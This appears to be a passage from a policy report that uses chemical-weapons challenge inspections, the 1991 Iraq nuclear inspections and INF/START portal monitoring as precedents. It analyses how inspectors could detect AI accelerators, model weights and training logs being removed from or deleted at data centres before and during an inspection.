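The shortage gets worse once the inspectors go inside. With 18 people still assigned to the posts, Chamberlain's team has 12 left, and on the same eight-hour shifts only four of them are inspecting at any moment. Over 84 hours they can do 336 hours of work, or less than seven hours for each of the site's 50 or so structures. Even this overstates the time available, since the 12 include the leader, the logistics officer and the paramedic.

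The workshop experts do not seem to have done this calculation. They suggested that three or four groups of two or three inspectors watch the main gate, other parts of the perimeter and some key buildings. If that means 6 to 12 people on duty at a time, a round-the-clock watch would take 18 to 36 inspectors, and 36 is more than the whole team.

Twelve-hour shifts are the simplest remedy. They would free six people at Chamberlain, and gate inspectors have less to write up afterward than inspectors who search buildings. Leaving one person at each post would free nine, but one inspector cannot search a lorry and watch the gate at the same time.

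The host can also reduce the number of exits. On the second day inside Chamberlain, the inspectors discover that the government has told all the workers to stay at home, which allows it to seal every gate but one. If the team kept the bridge post, it would then need 12 people outside instead of 18. But the inspectors have almost nobody to interview, and they lose time while officials look for the keys to several buildings. A guilty government might accept easier monitoring of its exits in return for hindering the inspection inside.

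### Iraq, June 1991

The best-documented case of evidence being taken out by the back gate comes from the nuclear inspections in Iraq after the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare any material that could be used in nuclear weapons, along with the equipment for making it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to check the declaration, with help from a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). Iraq replied that it had no such material.

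Thorne (1992), who belonged to the small team that organised the IAEA's inspections, describes what happened next in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. Soon after the first inspectors left in May, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near the country's main nuclear research centre. These turned out to be magnets for calutrons, which enrich uranium by using magnetic fields to separate its isotopes. The second inspection became an effort to track them down.

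The inspectors first tried to enter a barracks at Abu Gharaib, but Iraqi officials kept them out. On 26 June, members of the UN Security Council described what had happened (*Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting*, 1991). According to the American delegate, Iraqi crews were removing equipment while officials blocked the inspectors, who at one point had to step aside to let heavy moving equipment into the site. The French delegate complained of a four-day delay. By the time the inspectors got in, the equipment was gone.

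On 28 June the inspectors went to the Fallujah Military Transport Command without telling the Iraqis where they were going. Officers refused to let them in. David Kay, the acting chief inspector, asked that no vehicles or equipment move until his team had inspected the site, but the Iraqi military ignored the request, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Sixth Meeting* (1991).

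During the argument at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit. Two others drove after it onto a motorway. Thorne writes that they found nearly 100 heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. The Iraqis had left in such a hurry that much of it was only partly covered, and several vehicles had stalled. Soldiers fired into the air as the inspectors tried to photograph the lorries, but the team still got detailed pictures. The Los Angeles Times (1991), citing an American government account, reported that these included film as well as stills.

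### What the photographs achieved

The inspectors stopped none of the lorries, but their photographs helped them recover the equipment. Rolf Ekeus, who headed UNSCOM, announced the same day that his inspectors had seen and photographed lorries loaded with the material they wanted to inspect, according to *United Nations Report, Friday, June 28* (1991). Two days earlier, Iraq's ambassador had assured the UN Security Council that his government was doing its best to comply. On the evening of Ekeus's announcement, the Council met, condemned Iraq's conduct and sent the heads of the IAEA and UNSCOM to Baghdad with the UN's top disarmament official.

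By 5 July the mission had reported that Iraq had promised immediate access and the right to stop and inspect moving vehicles, according to a United Nations chronology. Thorne writes instead that the visit brought no immediate positive response. But on 7 July, nine days after the chase, Iraq handed over a list of its enrichment equipment and where to find it. It also admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported to the IAEA. The inspectors then found most of the equipment buried at sites across the desert. The Iraqis had tried to destroy some of it with explosives, but the magnets were too thick.

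The photographs were one reason among several. Iraq had just lost a war and was under economic sanctions, which other governments were pressing to tighten. The inspectors also had unusually good intelligence. Abu Gharaib is still a useful comparison, because Iraq was under the same pressure there and the inspectors had even seen some of the objects before they vanished. At Fallujah, the inspectors had pictures of the equipment being moved, which made it much harder for Iraq to keep denying that it existed.

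Tucker's experts argued that a violator of the Chemical Weapons Convention would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building containing filled munitions, because refusing entry would do it less political damage than being caught. But refusing entry does much more damage if someone is filming the lorries as they leave the site.

The pictures were convincing only because they showed recognisable equipment. Specialists who had worked on calutrons in the American wartime bomb project had already studied the evidence, and few civilian factories have much use for magnets of that size. A photograph of a closed lorry, or of 40 plain drums, would have proved much less. Searching the vehicles afterward was no substitute for the pictures. According to a UN photograph caption, UN specialists examined a lorry from the convoy several days later and found nothing suspicious.

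### Would the same methods work under Part X?

Much of what worked at Fallujah would be impossible, or against the rules, in a challenge inspection. The Iraqis did not know which site the inspectors would visit until the team was at the gate. A state that used all the time Part X allows could send 100 lorries out through one gate, one every 14 minutes, during the first day, when exits are not recorded.

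The inspectors would also have much less freedom to move. They could use a water tower only if it stood inside the perimeter band and the state agreed to let them climb it. They could not drive several miles across country after a convoy. Iraq later promised UNSCOM the right to stop convoys, but these inspectors would not have that right.

Part X improves on the Iraqi case in one way. Inspectors have the right to watch every exit, so they could post people at the rear gate as soon as they arrived, instead of finding it by luck. The staffing formula matters a great deal, because a team with too few people might not cover the gate the convoy uses.

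The response to the inspectors' report would probably differ too. The Security Council could tell Iraq that sanctions would continue until it complied. The OPCW's Executive Council can recommend measures, but a government that had not just lost a war might decide to wait out the criticism, even if film of its lorries had been shown on television.

Another stand-off that September was over much smaller evidence. Acting on intelligence, the inspectors entered two buildings in central Baghdad and found papers from Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, left there through a security lapse. Iraqi officials refused to let the team leave the car park with the papers, and the confrontation lasted three days and nights in front of television cameras. The inspectors kept a progress report that, according to Thorne, established that Iraq had been working on the design of an implosion bomb. With a day's warning,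 an employee could have taken that report home in a briefcase, and Part X would have exempted the briefcase from search.

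## What could leave an AI facility before inspectors enter?

As in Iraq, some of the evidence at an AI facility would have to be moved by lorry, and some would fit in a briefcase. Much of it would be in files, which staff could copy or erase without carrying anything out.

### What inspectors would look for

No treaty yet defines a breach, so what counts as evidence of one depends on which rules governments choose. One detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers want to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval for those above 10²². It would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents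 outside declared facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, so three ordinary eight-chip servers in one undeclared building would break the limit.

| Suspected breach | Best evidence | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared accelerators | The accelerators themselves | Serial numbers missing from the register, purchase records, unexplained power use |
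| A forbidden training run | Training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved along the way) | Configuration records of which chips took part and how they were connected, code, training data |
| A forbidden model | The weights | Test results, records of people using the model |

Undeclared accelerators are the simplest case. Under the MIRI draft, each government files a register of its larger clusters, with serial numbers where they exist, and updates it at least every 90 days. Inspectors could compare the register with the chips in the racks, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that basic serial numbers would not stand up to a determined adversary. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), on American export controls, makes a similar point with a criminal case. In 2026 prosecutors charged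 three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and the allegations illustrate how a company can fake an on-site inspection.

A forbidden training run is harder to prove because the accelerators look the same afterwards. On the MIRI team's assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same rate per chip, 1,000 would take about 12 days and 10,000 about 28 hours, and the chips could then return to permitted work. Inspectors would therefore depend on records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests requiring chips to keep activity logs, which inspectors could check against the declared purpose. It also suggests examining the records of large training runs.

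Inspectors would probably need the weights to prove that a site holds a forbidden model. They could test the weights or compare them with those of a model the operator had declared. A chatbot running on the site would show that some model was there, but not necessarily which one.

### Four ways to lose the evidence

The table gives rough times for removing or destroying evidence. They are estimates, since nobody seems to have published a timed trial.

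| Route | What it suits | Rough time | What stays on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| By vehicle | Accelerators, servers, banks of disks | Hours for 100 accelerators, days for 10,000 | Empty racks, cabling, power and cooling equipment |
| On a person | Weights and logs on a small drive | Minutes to hours | The original files |
| Over the network | Weights and logs | Minutes to hours | The original files |
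| Deletion inside the site | Weights, logs, configuration records | Seconds to about a day | The hardware, and any copies the staff forgot |

Suppose a crew can disconnect one eight-accelerator server and load it onto a vehicle every half hour. One crew could remove 100 accelerators in six and a half hours, and ten crews could remove 10,000 in about 63 hours. A very small facility might not need dismantling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container, which a lorry could tow away once unplugged.

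Data can leave much faster. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes. Copying them to a fast portable drive would take about half an hour, and so would sending them over a 10-gigabit connection, which is modest for a large data centre.

Deletion can be even faster. If the site encrypts its stored files, destroying the key makes them unreadable within seconds. Fully overwriting a large hard drive takes about a day, but the site can overwrite thousands of drives at once.

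The chemical rules can leave a site's exits unrecorded for the first 24 hours after notice, and without independent observers for the first 48 hours. A state could remove 100 accelerators before anyone had to record vehicles leaving. If it used ten crews to remove a 10,000-accelerator cluster, about a quarter would still be on site when inspectors reached the gates, but twenty crews could remove it all in time. The state could complete any of the three ways of dealing with data within the first 24 hours.

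Shorter notice would greatly reduce how much hardware could be removed. If inspectors reached the gates after 6 hours instead of 48, the same ten crews would have removed only about a tenth of the large cluster. Shorter notice would do very little to keep data on site, because half an hour is enough to remove it. To detect the weights leaving, somebody would have to be recording before the site's managers knew an inspection was coming.

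A site could also commit a new breach during the wait. The chemical weapons timetable permits up to 120 hours between notice and entry at an undeclared site. In that time, a site with 10,000 H100s could start a forbidden training run, finish it in 28 hours, send out the weights and wipe the disks.

### Why copying and deletion are different problems

A drum of nerve agent can only be in one place, so driving it out of the gate removes the evidence and moves the danger. A search at the exit deals with both. With model weights, a facility can erase the evidence without moving the model, or send out a copy while the evidence stays on site.

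| What the site does | Can inspectors find the weights there? | Has the model spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends out a copy and keeps the original | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes the only copy | No | No |
| Sends out a copy and deletes the original | No | Yes |

Exit controls can help prevent a forbidden model from spreading, but they cannot stop anyone from deleting it inside the building. A violator who only wanted to hide the model would have no reason to take it out. Deleting the only copy might satisfy a treaty meant mainly to prevent the model's use. But the violator would keep the accelerators and the know-how and could train the model again after the inspectors left, and other governments might never learn that it had existed.

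Inspectors who found the original weights would have strong evidence of a breach, but they could not tell who else had the model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led report, describes controlling data as possible in theory but credibly showing that nobody has copied it as "extremely difficult". Even an operator that had made no copies would find that hard to prove.

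*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes model locking, a measure to limit the spread of models. Accelerators would encrypt the weights during training, and nobody could run the model elsewhere without a key from an oversight body, so a copy that left the site would be much less useful. Model locking would not stop an operator from deleting the weights, and it would not cover models trained on accelerators without the lock.

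An agreement could deal with deletion by requiring the site to preserve its files from the moment of notice. But training software routinely discards old checkpoints to save space, and computers automatically overwrite their oldest logs. Switching everything off would stop these deletions, but it would also empty the accelerators' working memory, which might hold the best evidence of what they were doing. The site's own staff would have to preserve the files, just as staff at chemical sites carry out self-monitoring under the chemical rules.

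A better approach may be to make missing records count against the operator. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips have done and a verifier checks the records, partly by rerunning some of the declared work. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, similarly says inspectors' findings should match a data centre's usage reports. If a site with 1,000 H100s had lost 12 days of logs, its operator could no longer rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Deleting logs would therefore raise suspicion, so a dishonest operator would have to forge them instead. This only works at declared facilities, where the operator already has a duty to keep records.

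### What the proposals include

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that six include challenge inspections. The proposals contain much less detail about what happens between the request for an inspection and the inspectors' entry. Only the MIRI draft appears to set both a time limit for entry and a rule for the exits.

| | Chemical weapons rules | MIRI draft |
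|---|---|---|
| Longest wait before entry | 120 hours from the minimum notice, at an undeclared site | 24 hours from the decision to inspect |
| Checks on departing traffic | The state must start recording 24 hours after the minimum notice | Allowed from the decision to inspect |
| People leaving | Exempt from search | Officials may inspect them |
| Drawing of the perimeter | Detailed rules | None in the inspection paragraph |
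| Data leaving by cable | No duty to record it | Not mentioned in the inspection paragraph |
| Deletion | Outside the scope of exit monitoring | Not mentioned in the inspection paragraph |
| Blocking an inspection | Three-quarters of the Executive Council | Any member of the draft's own Executive Council |

The draft clearly improves on Part X for evidence that somebody has to carry out. The team would get in within 24 hours, and an employee with a drive in a pocket would no longer be exempt from a search. But the exit rule permits searches without requiring anyone to do them. It allows "officials from a Party" to inspect people and vehicles, which could mean officials of the suspected state. Foreign officials would have to reach the site first. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get to any sizeable cluster within 12 hours from an international airport, so even after landing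 they might take half of the 24 hours to reach the gate.

The last row of the table shows the larger weakness. The draft's Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and must approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The accused country would also learn of the suspicion during the Council's discussion, before the 24 hours began. Raising the concern first through the draft's dispute procedure would give even more warning, because the accused country has five days to reply. The draft allows a government to request an inspection directly, and one worried about losing evidence would be wise to do so.

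For accelerators, the more useful rules apply before anyone requests an inspection. Under the draft, a government must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval. It may not destroy chips without oversight, even broken ones. Taking unreported accelerators out of a declared facility by lorry would itself be a breach, much as moving a missile was under START once inspectors had named the base. Inspectors at the gate would only have to show that nobody had approved the load, not that it was suspicious.

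Scher and Thiergart go further and propose permanent controls at data centres. Everything entering or leaving would pass through a few gates monitored by both sides, an arrangement they borrow from the START treaty. They think existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if the other side could share in the monitoring. Because monitoring would be continuous, traffic in and out would already be recorded during the first day after an inspection request.

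They rate the feasibility of this as "High", meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle, and estimate that it would take less than two years. The estimate assumes political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings. The rating covers only physical traffic. They note that joint monitoring of network traffic might be desirable to reduce the risk of weights leaving improperly, but that part of their report does not cover it. Elsewhere they judge that it may be easy to verify that a data centre is secure against chip theft, and harder to verify the much stronger security that weights need. This fits the difference in how long chips and weights take to remove.

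In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful about cameras and inspections. They suggest cameras to detect people moving or tampering with chips, inspections to look for undeclared clusters, and checks for hidden rooms during construction. But they class all of these as supplements, because each is limited in scope or can be evaded. Their six main methods include security features that make accelerators log their own activity, devices that intercept data passing between accelerators, and programmes for whistleblowers.

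The logging methods help against deletion because they create records before anyone asks for an inspection. Those records would have to be stored where the operator could not erase them. Several of these technologies also need years of development. Whistleblowers are available now, and their memories of a training run are much harder to erase than data on a disk.

Other work supports quick inspections but does not settle how quick they should be. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends that inspections often come at short notice and at random times, to prevent cover-ups. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today. It also reports another team's judgement that the highest level of AI auditing, which includes short-notice inspections, is not yet feasible. The two ratings are compatible because that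 level also requires destructive hardware tests and monitoring designed to catch active deception, which are much harder than sending people to count accelerators.

### What nobody has specified

No published proposal appears to set out an AI equivalent of the whole perimeter phase. The physical part would be fairly easy to write, since the chemical rules already explain how to draw a boundary and list what inspectors may do there. Three questions about data have no similar precedent.

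- **Where does the site end?** An operator might train a model in one building and store the weights in another, perhaps in a different country. An administrator at home could log in and delete them. A line drawn 10 metres outside the walls would include neither the second building nor the administrator.
- **When does somebody start recording network traffic, and who does it?** A duty that began 12 hours after the inspectors landed, like the one for vehicles, would come far too late. A government would also have to decide whether a site could stay connected during the wait, when cutting it off might interrupt a service with millions of users.
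- **What must the operator preserve?** A workable rule would have to name the logs, checkpoints and configuration records that the operator must keep, and for how long before any request. It would also need to allow for routine deletion.

Governments could settle all three for declared facilities and install the necessary equipment before any dispute arose. They could not do this for a secret site. Inspectors who reached one within hours might still find the accelerators there, but the operator could have sent out or erased the weights before the inspectors' plane took off.

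## Could inspectors detect the removal of AI chips and servers?

Inspectors at the gates would have a good chance of catching a large removal of accelerators but a poor chance of catching a small one, mostly because of the hardware's size and weight.

Large sites keep their accelerators in cabinets called racks. In the GB300 NVL72, an NVIDIA design that Lenovo sells, each rack holds 72 accelerators in 18 trays. The rack is 2.29 metres high, 60 cm wide and 1.07 metres deep, and draws 135 kilowatts. *GB300 NVL72*, a page from the Indian server maker RDP, gives the total weight as 1.36 tonnes. That is plausible, because Lenovo's weights for the frame, trays and switches add up to nearly 0.9 tonnes without the power supplies, pipes and internal cabling. NVIDIA says the next model, the Vera Rubin NVL72, uses a later version of the same rack design, so these figures should not go out of date too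 quickly.

### Eighty-two lorries or one van

A site removing 100,000 accelerators, at 72 to a rack, would have to move 1,389 racks weighing about 1,890 tonnes. An articulated lorry can carry roughly 24 tonnes, or 17 racks. A site removing only 48 accelerators would probably choose stand-alone servers, because trays from a large rack need that rack's power and cooling. NVIDIA's DGX B300, an air-cooled server, holds eight accelerators and weighs 168 kg, so the six needed would load a large van to about its weight limit.

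The loading times in the table are assumptions: one hour for a crew to disconnect and load a rack, and half an hour for a server.

| | 100,000 accelerators | 48 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,389 racks | 6 servers |
| Weight | About 1,890 tonnes | About 1 tonne |
| Vehicles | 82 lorries | 1 van |
| Work for one crew | 1,389 hours | 3 hours |
| Work for ten crews | 139 hours | Under an hour |
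| Chance that everything gets out if inspectors search one vehicle in three at random | Practically nil | 67% |

Gate checks would detect the large removal if they started in time, but the chemical weapons timetable allows 48 hours before inspectors reach the gates. In that time, ten crews could remove 480 of the 1,389 racks, about a third. Thirty crews could remove them all in 46 hours, with a lorry leaving every 34 minutes, though few sites could find that many crews and lorries at a day's notice.

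The site could use fewer lorries by taking only the trays. The 25,000 trays weigh 725 tonnes, or 31 lorry loads instead of 82. But this would leave 1,389 empty racks for the inspectors to find, and if each tray took a crew ten minutes, the work would take three times as long.

Whether the van's load matters depends on the treaty. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, one B300 has the capacity of about 2.5 H100s, so the van would carry about 120 H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities. On that draft's assumptions, the van's load could complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three months. The load would matter little under an agreement meant only to stop training runs on 100,000 accelerators.

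### Portal monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna

The best precedent for checking hardware at a gate comes from nuclear arms control. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. It also let each country keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories around the clock for up to 13 years, an arrangement called portal monitoring. Soviet inspectors went to a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile, and American inspectors went to a plant in Votkinsk, Russia, that had assembled the SS-20. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the fence but could not enter the plant.

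Votkinsk was the harder site to monitor because it still assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The SS-25 and the SS-20 had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. Their second stages differed in length by only 20 cm. The Americans worried that the plant might ship an SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister.

The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists publishes, required all large cargo to leave through one main gate, the portal. It allowed at most two other exits, which sensors monitored. Inspectors could weigh and measure any departing vehicle, and a vehicle too small or too light to hold a banned missile or its longest stage could leave.

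For anything larger, the plant had to declare in advance whether the vehicle contained a missile. If the plant said it did not, inspectors could look inside, and the host had to show that any large container or covered object was not a banned missile. If the plant declared a missile, inspectors could measure and X-ray its canister. They could also have a canister opened eight times a year, at times they chose.

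At Votkinsk the inspectors had television cameras, seals, an infrared device that measured the outline of each load, and sensors in the ground that set off an alarm when a vehicle left. Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, described this equipment in *The INF Treaty*. Five of his officers supervised the site, and most of the other Americans there worked for a contractor. Everyone, including the nurse, took 12-hour shifts at the monitors, according to a letter she wrote that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces.

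If an AI agreement covered 50 data centres and each needed 30 people, as the factory did, 1,500 people would have to live abroad. Better cameras and software should reduce that number, but inspectors would still have to open the lorries.

### The X-ray dispute

The X-ray machine, CargoScan, caused the worst dispute. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to how the Americans planned to store its data and run it safely. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviets refused to let it go through the machine. The railcar sat in a building in the American compound for more than a week while the two governments argued. On 9 March the Soviets announced that they were taking the railcar away, and they opened the missile's canister when the American commander asked. Two more missiles left that day after inspectors measured them by hand but did not X-ray them.

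The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. The experts settled the technical questions in five days, and CargoScan was working by the end of March, almost 21 months after the inspectors arrived. Governments that want X-ray machines at data centres should agree on the operating rules long before they need the machines. They should also keep a simpler check in reserve, as the INF negotiators did with the right to open canisters.

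Monitoring at Votkinsk continued under START from January 1995. Magna was covered only by the INF Treaty, and monitoring there stopped in 2001. Under START, monitors no longer X-rayed missiles, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the Pentagon agency that supplied the monitors. Instead, they recorded each missile's unique identifier as the missile left.

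START was also more precise about other traffic. Under the US State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, an annex to the treaty, the host had to announce any object large enough to be a missile at least 30 minutes before it reached the portal. If the host said that a vehicle contained no missile, its official chose how to prove it. The monitors might measure the cargo space, weigh the vehicle or look inside from a spot with a view of the whole interior. If they saw a container big enough for a missile, the official could open it, unload it or offer to have it X-rayed. The host therefore had some control over what the monitors saw, but unlike a host under Part X, it could not simply refuse.

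New START dropped the portal monitoring at Votkinsk, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the Bush administration had already left it out of a proposal to Russia in November 2008. The Center quotes Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START, as saying that the monitoring dated from a time when Washington worried about large numbers of spare launchers. Governments seem to keep portal monitoring only as long as they fear what might pass through the gate.

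### What size threshold would work for servers?

Portal monitoring was practical because a missile is large and of little use in pieces. At Magna, Soviet inspectors checked declared cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They could ignore almost everything else that left the plant, which saved time and protected the company's other secrets.

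| Object | Size | Weight | Accelerators | Smallest vehicle that could carry it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo at the Magna threshold | 3.68 m long, 1.02 m in diameter | Not given | n/a | Lorry |
| GB300 rack | 2.29 × 0.60 × 1.07 m | 1.36 tonnes | 72 | Small lorry |
| DGX B300 server | 0.90 × 0.48 × 0.44 m | 168 kg | 8 | Estate car |
| GB300 tray | 0.77 × 0.44 × 0.04 m | 29 kg | 4 | Any car |

A threshold set at the size of a rack would work much as it did for missiles, since inspectors could let cars and small vans through. But the site could evade it by taking the racks apart. To catch every tray, the threshold would have to be about the size of a large suitcase, and inspectors would need to look in every car boot, which Part X does not let them do for private cars. Two trays in a car boot would hold about 20 H100-equivalents, which is over the MIRI draft's limit.

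The threshold also provides less assurance each year as accelerators improve. NVIDIA advertises that Vera Rubin needs a quarter as many accelerators for training as the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. If that is right, a car boot will soon hold as much training capacity as a small van holds now.

Changing the site would probably work better than lowering the threshold. Staff could park outside an inner fence and walk in through a turnstile, which would keep private cars away from the servers. An employee could hide a storage drive in a pocket, but would struggle to hide a 29 kg metal tray that is 77 cm long. Every vehicle inside the fence would then be a commercial or government one, which inspectors could ask to search. The Americans did something similar at Magna, where they put a double fence with three exits around the part of the complex that had made Pershing motors.

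### What each control would catch

Weighing is the quickest check. If inspectors weigh each van as it enters and leaves, 12 trays would show up as an extra 348 kg. A weighbridge for lorries typically reads in steps of 10 or 20 kg, so it might miss a single tray, and a driver could hide several by leaving something of equal weight behind. Weighing is therefore best for choosing which vehicles to search.

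An X-ray could reveal rows of trays in a load that the manifest lists as office furniture. But the image might not show whether a tray is an accelerator tray or an ordinary server of the same shape, a problem similar to the one inspectors faced with the SS-25 missile. In that case, inspectors would have to open the box and read the serial number.

Serial numbers are useful only if inspectors have a list to compare them with. Under New START's annex on inspections, as NTI reproduces it, each side put a permanent identifier on every missile and heavy bomber and gave the other side the data. An AI agreement could require the same for every tray. A site could still move a label from a working tray to a broken one, so the label should break if anyone peels it off. Better still, inspectors could switch on a sample of the trays and read the identity stored in each accelerator.

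Seals on rack doors would show that somebody had opened a rack since the last visit, but not what the person took, and technicians would have to break them for every repair. They make more sense on things that are rarely opened, such as a store of spare trays. Baker and colleagues want a stronger measure, a tamper-resistant enclosure around the server, but in 2025 they still listed its design and manufacture among the unsolved problems.

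Cameras would be most useful at the loading bay. They would easily record 82 lorries and would also record a van, but not the contents of a closed crate. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors install cameras after counting the chips, mainly to confirm that declared chips stay in place. Both governments would need to trust the footage. In ordinary INF inspections, the host's escort took the photographs with the inspectors' own instant camera, which made two prints, one for each side. A modern system could send both governments the same digitally signed video, so that neither could alter it unnoticed.

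A fall in power use could help reveal removals made before anyone is watching the gates, because the electricity company's meter is already running when the notice arrives. The 1,389 racks would draw about 188 megawatts. If ten crews removed 240 of them in the first day, demand would drop by 17%. But one rack's draw can vary from 135 to 155 kilowatts depending on its workload, so a change in workload might cause a similar drop across the site. The operator might also have switched the racks off without moving them, or might run electric heaters to hide the drop. The 48 accelerators in the van would account for less than 0.05% of the total, too little for any meter to distinguish from normal variation.

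### Chip location checks

A location check estimates how far a chip is from several servers at known places by timing its replies to their messages. The chip signs each reply with a secret key stored inside it. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can be no more than 500 km from the server, since the signal has to travel both ways. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem further away, but it can seem nearer only if somebody has copied its key into another device. Scher and Thiergart regard theft of the key as the main weakness.

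The method suits export controls, because it could show that a chip sold to one country was no longer there. It is much less useful in a challenge inspection, because a lorry could take the racks to a warehouse 20 km away and the response times would hardly change. Chips in a lorry have no power, so they would not respond. If 10,000 chips stopped responding an hour after the notice, that would suggest removal, but the operator could say that it had shut them down for the inspection.

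The technology was not ready for this job in 2025. Scher and Thiergart thought it would need newly made chips, or a second processor attached to existing ones, and probably better protection against tampering. Baker and colleagues also found that chips would need new security designs and that owners might have to replace insecure ones. Lenovo's guide to the GB300 rack, updated in May 2026, lists secure start-up and a module that can prove to a remote computer which software is running, but no location check. The manufacturer could add one in software, but a government that wanted to hide its chips could remove the check or disconnect the chips.

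### Empty racks and missing baselines

All these checks are stronger if inspectors know what the site held before the notice. INF inspectors spent their first two months visiting 133 declared Soviet facilities to confirm the number and type of missiles and other equipment at each. After that, a missing missile needed an explanation. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing the same for chips, first establishing where they are through declarations and inspections, or by monitoring the factories that make them, and then keeping track of them.

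A challenge inspection of an undeclared site has no such baseline. Suppose inspectors find a hall with 100 empty rack positions, each with liquid-cooling pipes and a power connection for more than 100 kilowatts. The previous generation of accelerator racks needed 125 to 135 kilowatts each, according to Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72*, and racks of ordinary servers rarely need close to that much. Inspectors could fairly conclude that somebody built the hall for accelerators, but not that any had ever arrived. The owner might be waiting for a delivery, or might have sold the old racks months ago.

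Coolant in the hoses would also suggest that machines had been running, since Lenovo ships its racks dry. Each GB300 tray has four high-speed network ports, one for each accelerator, so loose cables with worn labels would give a rough count of the accelerators removed. The electricity bills would show when the load stopped. If demand fell from 13.5 megawatts to almost nothing on the night after the notice, the owner would need to explain why. These traces would be evidence of a removal, but they would not show where the hardware went.

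Purchase records could supply part of the missing baseline if manufacturers had to report their sales by serial number, but they would not cover smuggled chips or chips the suspected state made itself. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden collections of chips as a separate task from accounting for known ones. Good gate checks at declared sites do little to help find hidden collections.

### Failed parts, upgrades and returns

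Some hardware leaves a data centre for ordinary reasons. Lenovo recommends that customers keep spare trays on site equal to at least 2% of those in use, so that technicians can replace a failed one by the next working day. At 2%, a site with 100,000 accelerators, four to a tray, would keep 500 spare trays. The 2% is not a failure rate, but if the site used all its spares in a year and returned the broken trays, about ten would leave each week, carrying 40 accelerators. The van in the earlier example would carry only slightly more than that, so inspectors could mistake its load for ordinary repairs.

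Inspectors could deal with most of this by requiring a replacement for every tray that leaves and checking the serial numbers of both. They would also need to test some of the returns, because a working tray looks the same as a broken one.

A simpler approach during a challenge inspection is to ban all computing hardware from leaving the site. A similar ban at a chemical factory would stop its deliveries, but a data centre delivers its product over cables. If ten of the site's 25,000 trays broke each week, a ban of eight and a half days would leave about a dozen broken trays in a sealed room. The operator would lose almost nothing, because it could still bring in spares. If the ban began at the moment of notice, any lorry that left with a rack would break it, much as moving a missile broke a similar ban under START.

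Some equipment might leave a site for legitimate reasons during an inspection. An operator replacing old racks with Vera Rubin models might have dozens of lorries booked for the week the inspectors arrive, and a building that rents space to several companies might have tenants moving out. Delaying those lorries could be expensive. The 14 days' notice of chip movements in the MIRI draft would help, because inspectors could check each load against a schedule that the operator had filed before anyone asked for an inspection. The operator of a secret site would have filed no schedule, so it could not use a planned upgrade as an excuse.

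## Could inspectors stop small storage media from leaving?

Searches at the gates would not reliably stop people from carrying a model out, because a very large model now fits on a card the size of a fingernail. Inspectors would have a better chance if they controlled the machines that staff would need to copy the model onto the card.

At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 1 terabyte (TB), half as much as at the two bytes assumed earlier. Lexar began selling a 2 TB microSD card in the spring of 2026, according to Android Central's *Lexar's 2TB Silver Plus made me excited about MicroSD cards again*. Consumers can't buy a larger microSD card, and one 2 TB card is priced at $230, according to SlashGear's *This Is The Highest-Capacity Micro SD Card You Can Buy Right Now*.

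The table compares the card with two kinds of solid-state drive (SSD), which also store data on chips. The copying times assume typical speeds, such as the 120 megabytes per second advertised for the card in Walmart's *SanDisk 2TB Extreme microSDXC UHS-I Memory Card*.

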